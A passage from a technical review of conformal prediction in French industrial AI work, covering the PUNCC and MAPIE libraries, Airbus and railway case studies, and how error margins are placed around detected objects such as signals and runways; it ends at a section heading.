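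Air Liquide, which supplies industrial gases, brought the problem of forecasting customer demand. It uses these forecasts to plan production and deliveries, and needs a margin of error to decide how much gas to keep in reserve. At a workshop in early 2022, Nabhan, Pasini and colleagues (2022) presented *Uncertainty Quantification for Customers Demand Forecasting*, joint work by Air Liquide, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, a sister institute in the Paris region. By August, the same four researchers had a full paper that used conformal prediction to build intervals around the forecasts. According to its abstract, Air Liquide's operations need forecasts with "rigorous Uncertainty Quantification". The team compared several conformal methods on the company's data using an early version of PUNCC, as Mendil and colleagues later noted in their paper on the library.

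Gas demand differs from the transport applications in two ways. A bad interval costs money or interrupts a supply, but no certifier has to approve the forecasting model. The data also form a time series, in which yesterday's demand influences today's, so exchangeability is doubtful from the start. (A later section covers how the methods coped.)

### A second French library

While the Toulouse group was developing PUNCC, the Paris consultancy Quantmetry was building another open-source library for conformal prediction, MAPIE (Model Agnostic Prediction Interval Estimator). Work on it began in 2021. Cordier and colleagues, most of them at Quantmetry, explain that such methods had only recently become available in Python, and mostly outside scikit-learn, the standard toolkit for conventional machine learning. They designed MAPIE to follow scikit-learn's conventions, so that an analyst who knows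 the toolkit can add prediction intervals with a few lines of code. A neural network written in another framework needs a small adapter first.

MAPIE was a separate project from DEEL, but it received financial support from Confiance.ai, as well as from Quantmetry and the Île-de-France region. Its developers also thank the AI research team at the tyre maker Michelin for discussions. Their reasons for building it overlap with those of the Toulouse engineers. They wanted a tool that would work with any model and give a proven level of coverage, and they argued that uncertainty estimates of this kind would help regulators check whether an AI system complies with the rules. However, the paper's examples are house prices, electricity demand and small photographs, and none is a certification case.

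### Speech recognition at Airbus

The papers on PUNCC and MAPIE appeared in the same 2023 conference volume as an Airbus study of speech recognition. Pilots receive instructions from air traffic controllers by radio and have to remember them while flying. An onboard program that transcribed these messages could reduce the load if the crew knew when to distrust it. In *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification*, Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to warn of unreliable transcriptions. They used wav2vec 2.0, an openly available speech recognizer, and 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a public collection of people reading books aloud.

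Their first method returns a list of possible sentences instead of one transcript. They measured quality by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A list counted as a failure if none of its sentences had a word error rate below 2%. They used conformal risk control to set the length of the lists so as to keep failures to at most 20%. The team aimed for slightly fewer failures, to allow for an unlucky calibration set, and about 82% of the lists succeeded. The abstract describes this as a word error rate below 2% with 80% confidence, which could easily mislead a reader, because the guarantee is only that at least one of roughly 30 sentences is that accurate, and it does not identify which one.

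Even when the team had the recognizer generate hundreds of candidates per recording, about 15% of the recordings had no candidate that met the target. No conformal procedure could therefore have reached 90% from those candidates.

A pilot cannot read 30 versions of an instruction, so the second method marks doubtful words in the single best transcript. A classifier looks at how often each word appears in the alternative sentences, and the conformal step labels the word as correct, wrong or uncertain (both labels). At a target of 90%, the labels included the true one for about 91% of all words. But only about one word in 18 was wrong, and coverage of those words was 51%, so almost half of the mistakes got no warning. Ernez and colleagues then calibrated separately for correct and wrong words. Coverage of the wrong words rose to 94%, but the average number of labels per word grew from 1.08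 to 1.68. The system therefore marked roughly two words in three as uncertain, so this version would not be much help in a cockpit either.

Zouzou and colleagues later listed this study among the aerospace uses of conformal prediction, as an application to air traffic control. The study was intended for that use, but its recordings contained no radio noise and no controllers. Ernez and colleagues said their next step would be to run tests on real air traffic data.

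### After Confiance.ai

Interest had spread beyond the original partners by 2024. Four researchers from the electricity company EDF worked with mathematicians at Orsay, near Paris, on *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (Principato, Stoltz and colleagues, 2024). Hierarchical data are figures that add up, such as regional totals that make up a national one. In Toulouse, Airbus and its partners moved on to runway detection, and Zouzou and colleagues published that work in 2025.

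Confiance.ai had ended by November 2025, when its former president, Fabien Mangeant, by then head of data and AI at Air Liquide, gave a talk on its results. In *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques*, Mangeant (2025) counts 13 industrial use cases, more than 50 software components and more than 130 guides and methods. These totals cover everything the programme did, from explaining predictions to detecting anomalies, so they don't measure its work on conformal prediction. Mangeant describes four tools from the catalogue, including PUNCC, which he presents as a way to add rigorous uncertainty estimates to any predictive model. A non-profit organization, the European Trustworthy AI Association, now promotes open-source methods and tools for the same purpose.

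Confiance.ai helped pay for one of the two French libraries, MAPIE, and included the other, PUNCC, in its catalogue. PUNCC has outlasted the programme. Mendil and colleagues started in 2023 with methods for only regression and classification, and in August 2026 its public repository also offered methods for object detection and anomaly detection.

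## What does the PUNCC library do?

PUNCC (Predictive UNcertainty Calibration and Conformalization) is a free Python library that builds conformal prediction sets from the output of a model the user supplies. Mendil and colleagues wrote it so that people without a background in the theory could get prediction sets in a few lines of code. It works with models built with scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Researchers can also use its components to build new conformal methods.

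### Predictor, calibrator and splitter

Each toolkit has its own commands for training a model and getting predictions. PUNCC's predictor is a wrapper that gives every model the same two commands, `fit` and `predict`. Some models need a little extra code. For example, a random forest in scikit-learn normally returns only the most likely label, but APS needs the probability of every label, so the user has to make the wrapper return those probabilities. PUNCC also has a wrapper that holds two models, for methods such as CQR that rely on both.

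The calibrator contains two functions. One computes the nonconformity score from a prediction and the true answer, and the other builds a prediction set from a new prediction and the threshold q̂. Users can choose functions from the library or write their own, but the two functions have to match. If the first divides each error by its expected size, the second has to multiply the threshold by the expected size of the error for the new input. A user who combined a scaled score with a constant-width interval would lose the guarantee.

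The splitter assigns examples to training or calibration. According to PUNCC's *API* guide, it can do this at random, divide the data into K parts for cross-validation, or follow a division the user has already made. A random split of images taken from film could put one frame of a railway signal in the training data and the next in the calibration data, which would make the network's errors look smaller than they will be on new signals. An engineer with such data should divide it by journey or by signal instead.

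### From data to interval

The railway engineer from the earlier example has a trained network and 19 calibration images with known distances. The engineer wraps the network in a predictor, sets up split conformal prediction with training switched off, and makes two function calls.

1. `fit`, with the 19 images and the true distances. PUNCC runs the network on each image, computes the absolute errors and stores them. The engineer has not yet given an error level, so there is no margin at this stage.
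2. `predict`, with a new image and α = 0.1. PUNCC checks that there are enough calibration examples for this α, takes the 18th smallest error (4.6 m) as the margin, and runs the network on the new image. If the network estimates 120 m, the call returns 120, 115.4 and 124.6.

If the network is untrained, the engineer can pass in the whole dataset. By default, `fit` then picks 80% of the examples at random, trains the network on them and calibrates on the other 20%. According to PUNCC's *Conformalization* page, `fit` ignores a custom division of the data if the full dataset is also supplied. An engineer who had separated the data by journey could therefore lose that separation by passing in both.

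According to its *Utils* page, PUNCC stops with an error unless α is greater than 1/(n+1), where n is the number of examples. With 19 images, this rules out α = 0.04, for which the theoretical margin is infinite. It also rules out α = 0.05, although in theory the largest error, 7.9 m, could serve as the margin. With one more image, PUNCC would accept α = 0.05.

### The methods on offer

The 2023 paper listed eight methods. The current version is 0.9.3, and Mendil and colleagues now list 13 procedures.

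| Task | Methods | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Split conformal, locally adaptive, leverage-weighted, CQR | At least 1 − α, if the data are exchangeable |
| Regression | CV+ | About 1 − 2α, if the data are exchangeable |
| Time series | EnbPI and a locally adaptive variant | Approximate; assumptions about the model's errors replace exchangeability |
| Classification | LAC, APS, RAPS | At least 1 − α, if the data are exchangeable |
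| Classification | Class-wise LAC | At least 1 − α for each class, if the data within it are exchangeable |
| Anomaly detection | Split conformal | At most α of normal examples flagged, if they are exchangeable |
| Object detection | Box-wise split conformal | At least 1 − α of detected objects fully inside their boxes, if the data are exchangeable |

In PUNCC, "locally adaptive" means the scaled score described earlier, in which a second model estimates the size of the error. The leverage-weighted method, recently added and based on a 2026 paper, replaces the second model with a calculation of how far an input lies from the centre of the training data. The user chooses how this distance affects the width of the interval.

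EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals) is for data such as electricity demand, where each value depends on earlier ones. It trains several models on random resamples of the data and measures the error on each example using only the models that did not train on it. After training, it replaces old errors with recent ones as the true values become known. PUNCC's *Theory overview* states that EnbPI's guarantee is only approximate and needs additional assumptions about the errors, for example that they all follow the same distribution.

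The 2023 paper marks one other method, weighted split conformal prediction, as needing extra assumptions. This method gives some calibration examples, usually the most recent ones, more influence than others. It is now an option within the ordinary split method, and it helps only if the weights reflect how closely each old example resembles the new one. Mendil and colleagues tested it and EnbPI on Australian electricity data, as a later section describes.

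Class-wise LAC computes a separate threshold for each label, so that high coverage of common classes cannot make up for poor coverage of a rare one. Every class therefore needs enough calibration examples of its own. At α = 0.01, the library's size rule would require at least 100 calibration images per class.

For anomaly detection, the user calibrates on normal examples only. A model scores how unusual each example looks, and PUNCC sets the alarm threshold so that a new normal example's score exceeds it with probability at most α. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee what share of real anomalies the system will catch, which is usually what a safety engineer most wants to know.

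Mendil and colleagues state in the project's README that, if the data are exchangeable, the probability that a prediction set misses the true output is at most the error level the user chose. This claim is too strong for CV+, even though the library call looks the same as for split conformal prediction.

### House prices and dog breeds

The results on house prices and photographs described earlier come from demonstrations of the library by its developers. In the housing test, the models predicted the median price in an area from facts such as household income and number of rooms. The developers used 10,000 examples in 20 rounds of cross-validation, with nine error levels from 10% to 90%. They did not tune the models and kept them simple, and one of the neural networks had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons.

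| Method | Underlying model | Coverage gap | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Neural network (PyTorch) | 0.02 | 1.22 |
| Split conformal | Neural network (TensorFlow) | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| CQR with CV+ | Gradient boosting | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Locally adaptive | XGBoost and nearest neighbours | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The coverage gap is the difference between measured and target coverage, so a gap of 0.02 means two percentage points. Much of the gap is probably due to chance. If each round tested about 500 areas, the measured coverage would differ from the true coverage by about 1.5 points on average, even with a perfect method. CQR with cross-validation did as well as the other methods, although it formally guarantees no coverage at error levels of 50% and above.

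The widths differ by a factor of two. The published table gives no single error level for them, so they are probably averages over all nine error levels rather than the widths of 90% intervals. The paper reports that at high coverage targets, the locally adaptive and CQR intervals were about half as wide as the constant ones.

The photographs came from two subsets of ImageNet, Imagenette (the dissimilar classes) and Imagewoof (the dogs). ResNet-50 had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes and was not retrained. The prediction sets were tested on 2,048 further images from each subset.

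| | Imagenette | Imagewoof |
|---|---|---|
| First guess correct | 55% | 26% |
| Correct label among the first five guesses | 77% | 45% |
| Coverage gap (APS and RAPS) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mean set size, APS | 7.45 | 40.63 |
| Mean set size, RAPS | 4.78 | 21.21 |

The average of 40.63 seems to include easy targets such as 10% coverage, in which case the lists at 90% would be longer still.

Valid coverage was easy to achieve in both experiments. Untuned networks and a classifier that misidentified three in four dogs still came within three percentage points of the target, because the sets grew to make up for the errors. Getting small sets required a better model or a more suitable score. Knowledge of the application can sometimes help too. For example, an engineer who knows that only ten breeds can appear can remove the other 990 labels before calibrating, which limits each set to ten labels.

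### What the library cannot check

PUNCC detects some mistakes in how a user calls it. It stops if the calibration set is too small for α, if someone asks for a prediction set before computing any scores, or if the settings conflict about whether the model has been trained. It cannot detect the mistakes that matter most to a certifier, because it receives only a model and tables of inputs and answers.

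PUNCC cannot detect whether the calibration data were independent of the training data. If a supplier delivers a finished network and the buyer calibrates it on images the supplier used for training, the calculation runs normally but produces margins that are too narrow. The buyer could discover this by using PUNCC's functions to measure coverage on new images, but only if those images were not used in training either.

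A test set does not help check whether the calibration data resemble the data met in operation, because the test images usually come from the same journeys as the calibration images. Only someone who knows where the images came from and where the trains will run can judge the resemblance.

PUNCC also cannot check whether the user fixed α beforehand. Because it stores the calibration scores, a user can request prediction sets at many error levels without recalibrating. This helps when studying how width changes with α, but the proof assumes that α does not depend on the calibration errors. Picking the level that gives the most attractive margin breaks that assumption, as does picking the score that way. A project can avoid this by recording α, the score and the source of the data before calibration.

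### How MAPIE differs

MAPIE, the other French library, shares much of PUNCC's core, including split conformal prediction, CQR, cross-validation methods and EnbPI. The two libraries differ more in what they offer beyond that core.

| | PUNCC | MAPIE (version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Margins for detected boxes | Yes | None listed |
| Anomaly detection | Yes | None listed |
| Separate thresholds by class | Built in for LAC | User repeats the calibration for each group |
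| Risk control | None listed | For classification and for labelling the pixels of an image |
| Tests of exchangeability | None listed | Yes |
| User sets the error level | When requesting predictions | When setting up the method |

MAPIE now has separate commands for training and calibration. Its developers call the calibration step "conformalization" to avoid confusion with the calibration of confidence scores. Users set the error level at the start, which makes it a little harder to choose one after seeing the results, although they can still start again with a different level.

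MAPIE's exchangeability tests check for patterns in the order of the examples, such as errors that grow over time. They can run on a fixed dataset or on labelled data that arrive during operation. The library's *Exchangeability Testing* guide warns users to keep the data in their original order, because shuffling would hide a shift. Anyone who runs such a test before using PUNCC must therefore do so before any random split. The guide also warns that passing a test does not prove exchangeability, since each test detects only some kinds of change. MAPIE can give a certifier evidence that PUNCC cannot, but neither library can confirm that future data will resemble the calibration set.

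### Use in certified development

In certified development, engineers who rely on a program's output without checking it separately usually have to show that the program is reliable enough for that purpose, a process called tool qualification. Mendil and colleagues do not claim in their paper or README that PUNCC has been qualified, though a company could have qualified a particular version for its own use.

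The public release of PUNCC provides little evidence to support certification. Its MIT licence lets anyone use and modify the code but comes with no warranty. PyPI, the site that distributes it, does not audit packages, and the files for version 0.9.3 have no provenance record linking them to the source code they were built from. The files do have checksums, so a team can prove that it used the same version throughout a project.

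The documentation also contains errors that an assessor would have to resolve. In describing CQR, the *Theory overview* states that the error rates for the two ends of the interval add up to 1, when they should add up to α. For object detection, PUNCC's overview uses one formula for all four sides of a box, subtracting the margin from each coordinate. This moves the left and lower sides outward, as intended, but it would move the right and upper sides inward, so the box could cut into the object. The code may well be correct, but a reviewer could not use this text as the requirement for checking it.

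For split conformal prediction, a team may not need to qualify the library. PUNCC lets users retrieve the stored scores, and an assessor can sort them and find the margin with a few lines of independent code. If the margin is constant, the onboard software needs only the network and that one number, so no part of PUNCC has to run on the train. The locally adaptive method gives narrower intervals but also needs its second model on board, and CV+ saves data but needs all K networks, so both add software to certify.

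## How are error margins put around detected pedestrians, signals and runways?

For a network that draws boxes, a constant margin is a number of pixels added to each side of the box. *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022) showed how to calculate this number for pedestrians. Later studies of railway signals and runways use the same method with a few changes.

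### Enlarging a box

A box is a list of four numbers, the pixel positions of its left, top, right and bottom sides. Vertical positions are measured downwards from the top of the image. The engineer starts with a trained detector and labelled calibration images.

1. Run the detector on every calibration image and match its boxes to the true ones. Two boxes match only if they overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.
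2. For each matched pair, measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short of the true box.
3. Sort these shortfalls and use the conformal rule to pick the margin.
4. Add the margin to every box that the detector draws on a new image.

Suppose the detector draws the box [100, 50, 140, 130] around a signal whose true box is [97, 52, 145, 131]. The predicted box is 3 pixels short on the left, 5 on the right and 1 at the bottom. At the top it extends 2 pixels beyond the signal, which counts as −2. With hats for the predicted positions, the scores are

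(x̂min − xmin, ŷmin − ymin, xmax − x̂max, ymax − ŷmax) = (3, −2, 5, 1).

This pair of boxes has an IoU of 0.81, which is good for a detector, but the predicted box cuts off part of the signal on three sides. The scores keep their signs because only errors that leave part of the signal outside the box count as failures, and a box that is too large still contains the whole signal.

If calibration gives a margin of 6 pixels on every side, the box becomes [94, 44, 146, 136] and contains the whole signal. It grows from 40 × 80 pixels to 52 × 92, and its area increases by about half. The railway and runway studies report the square root of the area ratio, which they call the stretch. Here the stretch is √(4,784/3,200), or about 1.22.

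A margin in pixels is called additive. A multiplicative margin is a percentage, calculated by dividing each shortfall by the width or height of the predicted box. The difference matters most for very small and very large boxes. A 6-pixel margin gives a distant signal of 10 × 20 pixels a stretch of 1.88, but a nearby one of 160 × 320 pixels a stretch of only 1.06. A 10% margin gives both a stretch of 1.2, adding 1 pixel to the left of the small box and 16 to the left of the large one. Which type wastes less space depends on whether the detector's errors grow with the size of the object.

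### Dividing the error level between four sides

A box fails if any one of its sides falls short. Giving each side a margin with a 10% failure rate could therefore leave up to 40% of the boxes cutting into their objects. De Grancey and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally between the sides:

P(at least one side falls short) ≤ α/4 + α/4 + α/4 + α/4 = α.

For α = 0.1, each side may fail 2.5% of the time. With 999 matched boxes, the engineer would take the 975th shortfall on each side instead of the 900th.

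The inequality holds however the errors on the four sides are related, but it can make the margins larger than necessary. The share of boxes that fail on at least one side equals the sum of the four error rates, α, only if no box fails on two sides at once. If the sides failed independently, coverage would be 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, only slightly above the 90% target. If they always failed together, coverage would be 97.5%. Real detectors are probably between these two cases, because a signal half hidden by leaves can be hard to locate on several sides.

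Andéol and colleagues proposed a simpler solution in the railway study described in the first section. They keep only the worst of the four shortfalls, which is 5 pixels in the example. Each box then has one score, and the ordinary conformal rule applies at the full α. But every side gets the same margin. If a detector often cuts off the top of a signal but places the other three sides well, those sides still get the large margin that only the top needs.

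### Pedestrians

De Grancey and colleagues counted a pedestrian as covered only if the enlarged box contained the whole true box. They tried calibrating for each side of the box separately, for whole boxes and for whole images. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) reports that De Grancey's team concluded the side-level and box-level versions were better suited to locating pedestrians.

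Andéol and colleagues also give a practical reason to prefer additive margins. A pedestrian close to the car fills much of the image, so a margin proportional to the size of the box would be too big to be useful. A driving system that treats the enlarged box as occupied space might then find no free road beside the person.

The pedestrian study reports its coverage figures with error margins at the 95% level. With 1,000 test pedestrians, a measured coverage of 90% would have a margin of about two percentage points. The railway and runway studies report coverage without such margins, so small differences between their methods are harder to judge.

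### Railway signals

The SNCF researchers and their partners began with a small trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), which used 1,395 images from 25 railway lines and a detector called DiffusionDet. Before they added margins, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their predicted boxes. Even a good detector can score this low. If each side of a predicted box is as likely to fall inside the signal's true edge as outside it, and the sides are independent, all four will fall outside only one time in 16.

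With a target coverage of 90%, additive margins raised coverage to 92.1% and multiplicative margins raised it to 89.4%. The multiplicative margins were 37% of the box's height at the top, 21% at the bottom, and 21–22% of its width at the sides. They would turn the example box into roughly [91, 20, 148, 147], with a stretch of 1.50. The detector evidently tended to cut off the tops of signals, a flaw that average precision, the usual measure of detector quality, would not have shown.

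The main study used 3,414 images from 41 videos of French railway lines, each about an hour and a half long and filmed from the driver's position. The team labelled 3,508 signals by hand. They tested YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet, three detectors with different designs that had already been trained on general photographs to recognize traffic lights. The team calibrated them on 1,914 images and tested them on the other 1,500. In a second experiment, they first trained YOLOv5m and DETR further on 1,414 of the images, leaving 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They also tried to train DiffusionDet further, but failed.

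The table gives the stretch for each method at α = 0.1, with the measured coverage in brackets.

| Detector | Worst side, additive | Worst side, multiplicative | Four sides, additive | Four sides, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 (93%) | 1.45 (94%) | 1.45 (95%) | 1.56 (96%) |
| DETR | 1.81 (99%) | 1.68 (98%) | 1.96 (100%) | 1.74 (99%) |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 (92%) | 1.53 (92%) | 1.88 (96%) | 1.69 (96%) |
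| YOLOv5m, further trained | 1.33 (94%) | 1.35 (92%) | 1.34 (95%) | 1.36 (93%) |
| DETR, further trained | 1.61 (95%) | 1.70 (94%) | 1.69 (96%) | 1.70 (95%) |

Every combination met the 90% target. The worst-side score gave smaller boxes than the four-way split in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. The gain was largest for DiffusionDet with additive margins, where the stretch fell from 1.88 to 1.53, leaving roughly a third less area for a later stage to search. The choice of score made little difference for YOLOv5m after it was trained further on railway images.

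Andéol and colleagues attribute the excess coverage of the four-way split to the Bonferroni correction. The DiffusionDet results fit this explanation, with coverage of 96% with the correction and 92% without it. But the correction does not explain why DETR reached 98–99% with worst-side scores, which don't use it and should give close to 90% on average. One possible reason is that DETR matched few signals before it was trained on railway images, so both the margin and the measured coverage would depend largely on chance.

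Additive and multiplicative margins performed about equally well. The team notes that the stretch slightly favours multiplicative margins because it measures proportional growth.

### Runways

On an aircraft, the detector would be the first stage of a vision-based landing system. It finds the runway in a camera image and crops the image to the box. A second network locates the runway's four corners in the crop, and a third stage uses them to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Zouzou and colleagues point out that this calculation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The box has to contain the whole runway, because a crop that cuts off the near end can lose two corners. But the box cannot be very large, because resizing a loose crop makes the corner positions less accurate.

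The Airbus team used LARD, a public dataset of images from landing approaches. They trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images. The test set had 2,315 images, some real and some synthetic, and the team set aside 20% of it, about 460 images, for the conformal experiments. They calculated four separate margins with PUNCC, using the Bonferroni correction and α = 0.3.

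| Detector and margin | Average margin (pixels) | Stretch | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, additive | 8.8 | 1.16 | 77.1% |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 12.2 | 1.13 | 75.9% |
| YOLOv6, additive | 7.0 | 1.13 | 75.7% |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 9.9 | 1.11 | 73.9% |

All four results exceed the 70% target, and much of the excess comes from the correction, which divides α among the four sides. At α = 0.3, each side may fail 7.5% of the time, so even if the sides were independent, coverage would be 0.925⁴, or 73.2%. With about 460 images, a difference of two or three points between variants could easily be chance. The multiplicative margins have more pixels but less stretch because most of their pixels are on large, nearby runways.

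#### Conformal average precision

Ordinary average precision is a poor measure of whether a box contains the whole runway, because a box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The metric is calculated by ranking the predicted boxes by confidence and averaging precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) over the levels of recall (the share of real objects found). With the 0.5 threshold, the unmodified detectors scored 97% and 98%.

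Zouzou and colleagues added a second condition based on intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that lies inside the predicted one. Their conformal average precision counts a predicted box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5 and its IoA is exactly 1. In the railway example, the original box has an IoU of 0.81 and an IoA of 0.82, so it fails. Adding 6 pixels to the box lowers the IoU to 0.79 but raises the IoA to 1, so it passes. The IoA condition ensures that the predicted box covers the whole true box, and the IoU condition limits how much larger it can be.

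| Detector | Ordinary average precision | Conformal average precision |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| with additive margins | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| with multiplicative margins | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| with additive margins | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| with multiplicative margins | 96.7% | 52.7% |

The rise in score from about 1% to 53–57% overstates the change in the boxes. Each LARD image has one labelled runway, so a box that cuts into it counts as both a wrong detection and a missed runway. If three quarters of the boxes contain the whole runway at every confidence level, precision is about 0.75 and recall cannot exceed 0.75, so the score is roughly 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Squaring each variant's measured coverage comes within about three percentage points of its published score. By the same reasoning, a score of 1% means that about one box in ten already contained the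 whole runway, much as in the first railway trial.

Many of the original boxes cut off only a small part of the runway, despite the score of 1%. When the team averaged the results over IoA thresholds from 0.8 to 1, the original detectors scored 47% and 52%, and the versions with margins scored 81–82%. However, even a small cut can remove a corner of the runway, so the strict score is closer to what the landing system needs.

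#### An error level of 30%

At α = 0.3, the guarantee allows up to three in ten detected runways to extend outside their boxes. In the experiment, the calculation worked on runway images, and a good detector needed only fairly small margins to reach 70% coverage. This does not establish that the boxes would still be usable at an error level suitable for landing.

Zouzou and colleagues note that a user can choose a smaller α to raise the conformal score. The margins would then depend on rarer and larger errors. At α = 0.01, the Bonferroni correction allows each side of the box to fail only once in 400 cases, and calibration needs at least 399 matched runways to give any finite margin. The IoU condition also becomes harder to meet as the boxes grow, and at α = 0.3 the margins had already reduced the IoU of some boxes to below 0.5.

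Results from road scenes suggest how fast margins can grow as the coverage target rises. *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection* (Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at several coverage targets on BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. The published region sizes imply that the typical margin with the Bonferroni correction rises from about 11 pixels at 80% coverage to 56 at 99%. Margins for runways may grow more slowly, because runways are easier to locate than partly hidden cars, but a test at 30% cannot show whether they do.

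The 30% is also a rate per image, and a landing system processes many images during one approach. Consecutive frames are very similar, so the same error may persist for several seconds. The 77% coverage is for real and synthetic images combined, and it could be lower on the real ones.

### Smaller margins and several classes

Cyusa Mukama and colleagues tried to avoid the unnecessarily wide margins of the Bonferroni correction by using a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together. If errors on the left and right of a box often occur together, they can use the copula to set a less strict level for each side without pushing the failure rate of the whole box above α. Unlike the worst-side score, this method keeps a separate margin for each side.

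The team reported the size of its prediction regions as four-dimensional volumes, which exaggerate the differences between methods. Half the fourth root of a volume gives a typical margin per side. These are the margins for BDD100K, in pixels, using the version that estimates the copula directly from the data.

| Target coverage | Bonferroni | Worst side | Copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
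| 90% | 17.8 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| 95% | 27.5 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| 99% | 56.1 | 57.3 | 54.5 |

At 80–95%, most of the reduction in margins came from switching to the worst-side score. At 99%, the worst-side score did slightly worse than Bonferroni. The copula always gave the smallest margins, but the gain over the better of the two simpler methods was under two pixels. The gain was larger on KITTI, a smaller German dataset, where results also varied much more between runs. Ries and colleagues chose Bonferroni partly because a copula has to be estimated from the calibration data, which makes it more complicated and possibly more sensitive to distribution shift. Bonferroni's simple inequality is also easier for a certifier to check.

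Scaling the scores can also make the enlarged boxes tighter. Ries and colleagues trained a detector to estimate its own error for each side of a box and used these estimates to scale the scores. On KITTI, with a box-level coverage target of 60%, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes from 75% to 80%. Coverage fell from 75% to 72%, so part of the improvement came from covering slightly fewer objects, although both figures were well above the target.

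The French studies each deal with a single class of object. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, argue that this makes the approach unsuitable for street scenes, where a detector may confuse a car with a truck. Their method first builds a prediction set of labels with 99% coverage for each class. It then gives the box the largest margin of any class in the set, so the guarantee still holds when the most likely label is wrong.

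Timans and colleagues combine 99% coverage for the labels with 90% for the boxes to get an overall guarantee of 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%. Multiplying the rates assumes that label errors and box errors are independent. Ries and colleagues consider independence unlikely, since distance and poor visibility make both tasks harder, but they show that the bound also holds if the two kinds of success tend to occur together. The assumption makes little difference at these levels, because adding the error rates, as in the Bonferroni correction, guarantees 89% however the errors are related.

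Allowing for label errors makes the boxes larger. When Ries and colleagues used a two-step method of this kind on KITTI, the average IoU fell from 75% to 68% with fixed margins and from 80% to 77% with scaled ones. They did not try it on their other two datasets, where the classifier was less certain and the label sets would have been larger.

### Only detected and matched objects

These guarantees apply only to objects that the detector found and that the engineer could match to a true box. If the detector misses a signal, there is no box to enlarge. Suppose a line has 100 signals, the detector finds 60 of them, and 54 of the enlarged boxes contain the whole signal. Box-level coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% target, but 46 of the 100 signals have no box that fully contains them.

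Choosing a detector by the size of its margins can favour one that finds fewer objects. Before further training, YOLOv5m had the smallest stretch of the three railway detectors but also the lowest average precision, 0.23 against 0.45 for DiffusionDet. Andéol and colleagues explain that it drew few boxes but placed them accurately.

The matching threshold affects the result in a similar way. The railway study accepted pairs with an IoU of at least 0.3, which allows quite poor boxes into the calibration data. A stricter threshold would remove the pairs with the largest errors and so reduce the margins, but the stated coverage would still be 90%. In the first railway trial, DiffusionDet's average precision was 0.84 at a threshold of 0.3 but 0.33 at 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have excluded many of its detections from the guarantee. An assessor therefore needs to know the matching threshold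 and the share of objects matched, as well as α and the margin.

On a moving train there is no true box to compare with, so nobody can tell whether the guarantee covers a new box. A reflection that the detector mistakes for a signal gets the same margin as a real signal. The engineer can claim only that if a box overlaps a real signal by at least the matching threshold, the enlarged box will contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time on average.

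The railway images may also make missed signals look rarer than they are. The team selected frames by running an existing detector with a low confidence threshold, then labelled every visible signal in those frames. A signal that this detector missed completely could enter the dataset only if something else in the same frame triggered a detection.

Both teams acknowledge that a larger margin, whether set by the copula method or the two-step method, cannot make up for a missing box. The engineer can lower the detector's confidence threshold so that it draws more boxes, but this also causes more false alarms. Andéol and colleagues later developed a method that calibrates this threshold together with the margins.

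## Can the guarantee cover objects that the detector misses?

A guarantee can count missed objects if it applies to whole images instead of single boxes. Each calibration example is then an image with all its true boxes, which a person has drawn around every object, including those the detector misses. An engineer can measure how much of that set the detector leaves uncovered, and missed objects add to the total.

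Treating each image, rather than each signal, as one example also requires a weaker assumption about the data. Two signals in one photograph share the same light and weather, so it is hard to justify treating them as independent.

### Scoring a whole image

In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues compared three losses for an image. In all three, several predicted boxes can together cover a signal, for example when two boxes each contain half of it.

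- The threshold loss is 1 if the enlarged boxes fully cover fewer than 75% of the signals, and 0 otherwise. De Grancey and colleagues had used this criterion for pedestrians, and the 75% was an arbitrary choice.
- The box loss is the share of signals that the enlarged boxes do not fully cover.
- The area loss is the share of a signal's area left outside the boxes, averaged over the signals in the image.

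These invented cases show how far the losses can disagree about an image with four signals.

| Result | Threshold loss | Box loss | Area loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three covered, one with 10% outside | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| All four with 5% outside | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Two covered, two missed completely | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the area loss, the second case is nearly perfect, although each missing strip could contain part of a lamp. If an image contains one to three signals, reaching 75% requires all of them. The threshold loss is therefore strict for most railway images, which contain about one signal on average.

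An image without signals has a loss of zero, which lowers the average. If four images in ten were empty, an average loss of 10% would allow an average of nearly 17% on the images that contain signals.

None of the three losses can increase as the margin grows, so conformal risk control can choose the smallest margin that keeps the expected loss at or below α.

### Railway signals, image by image

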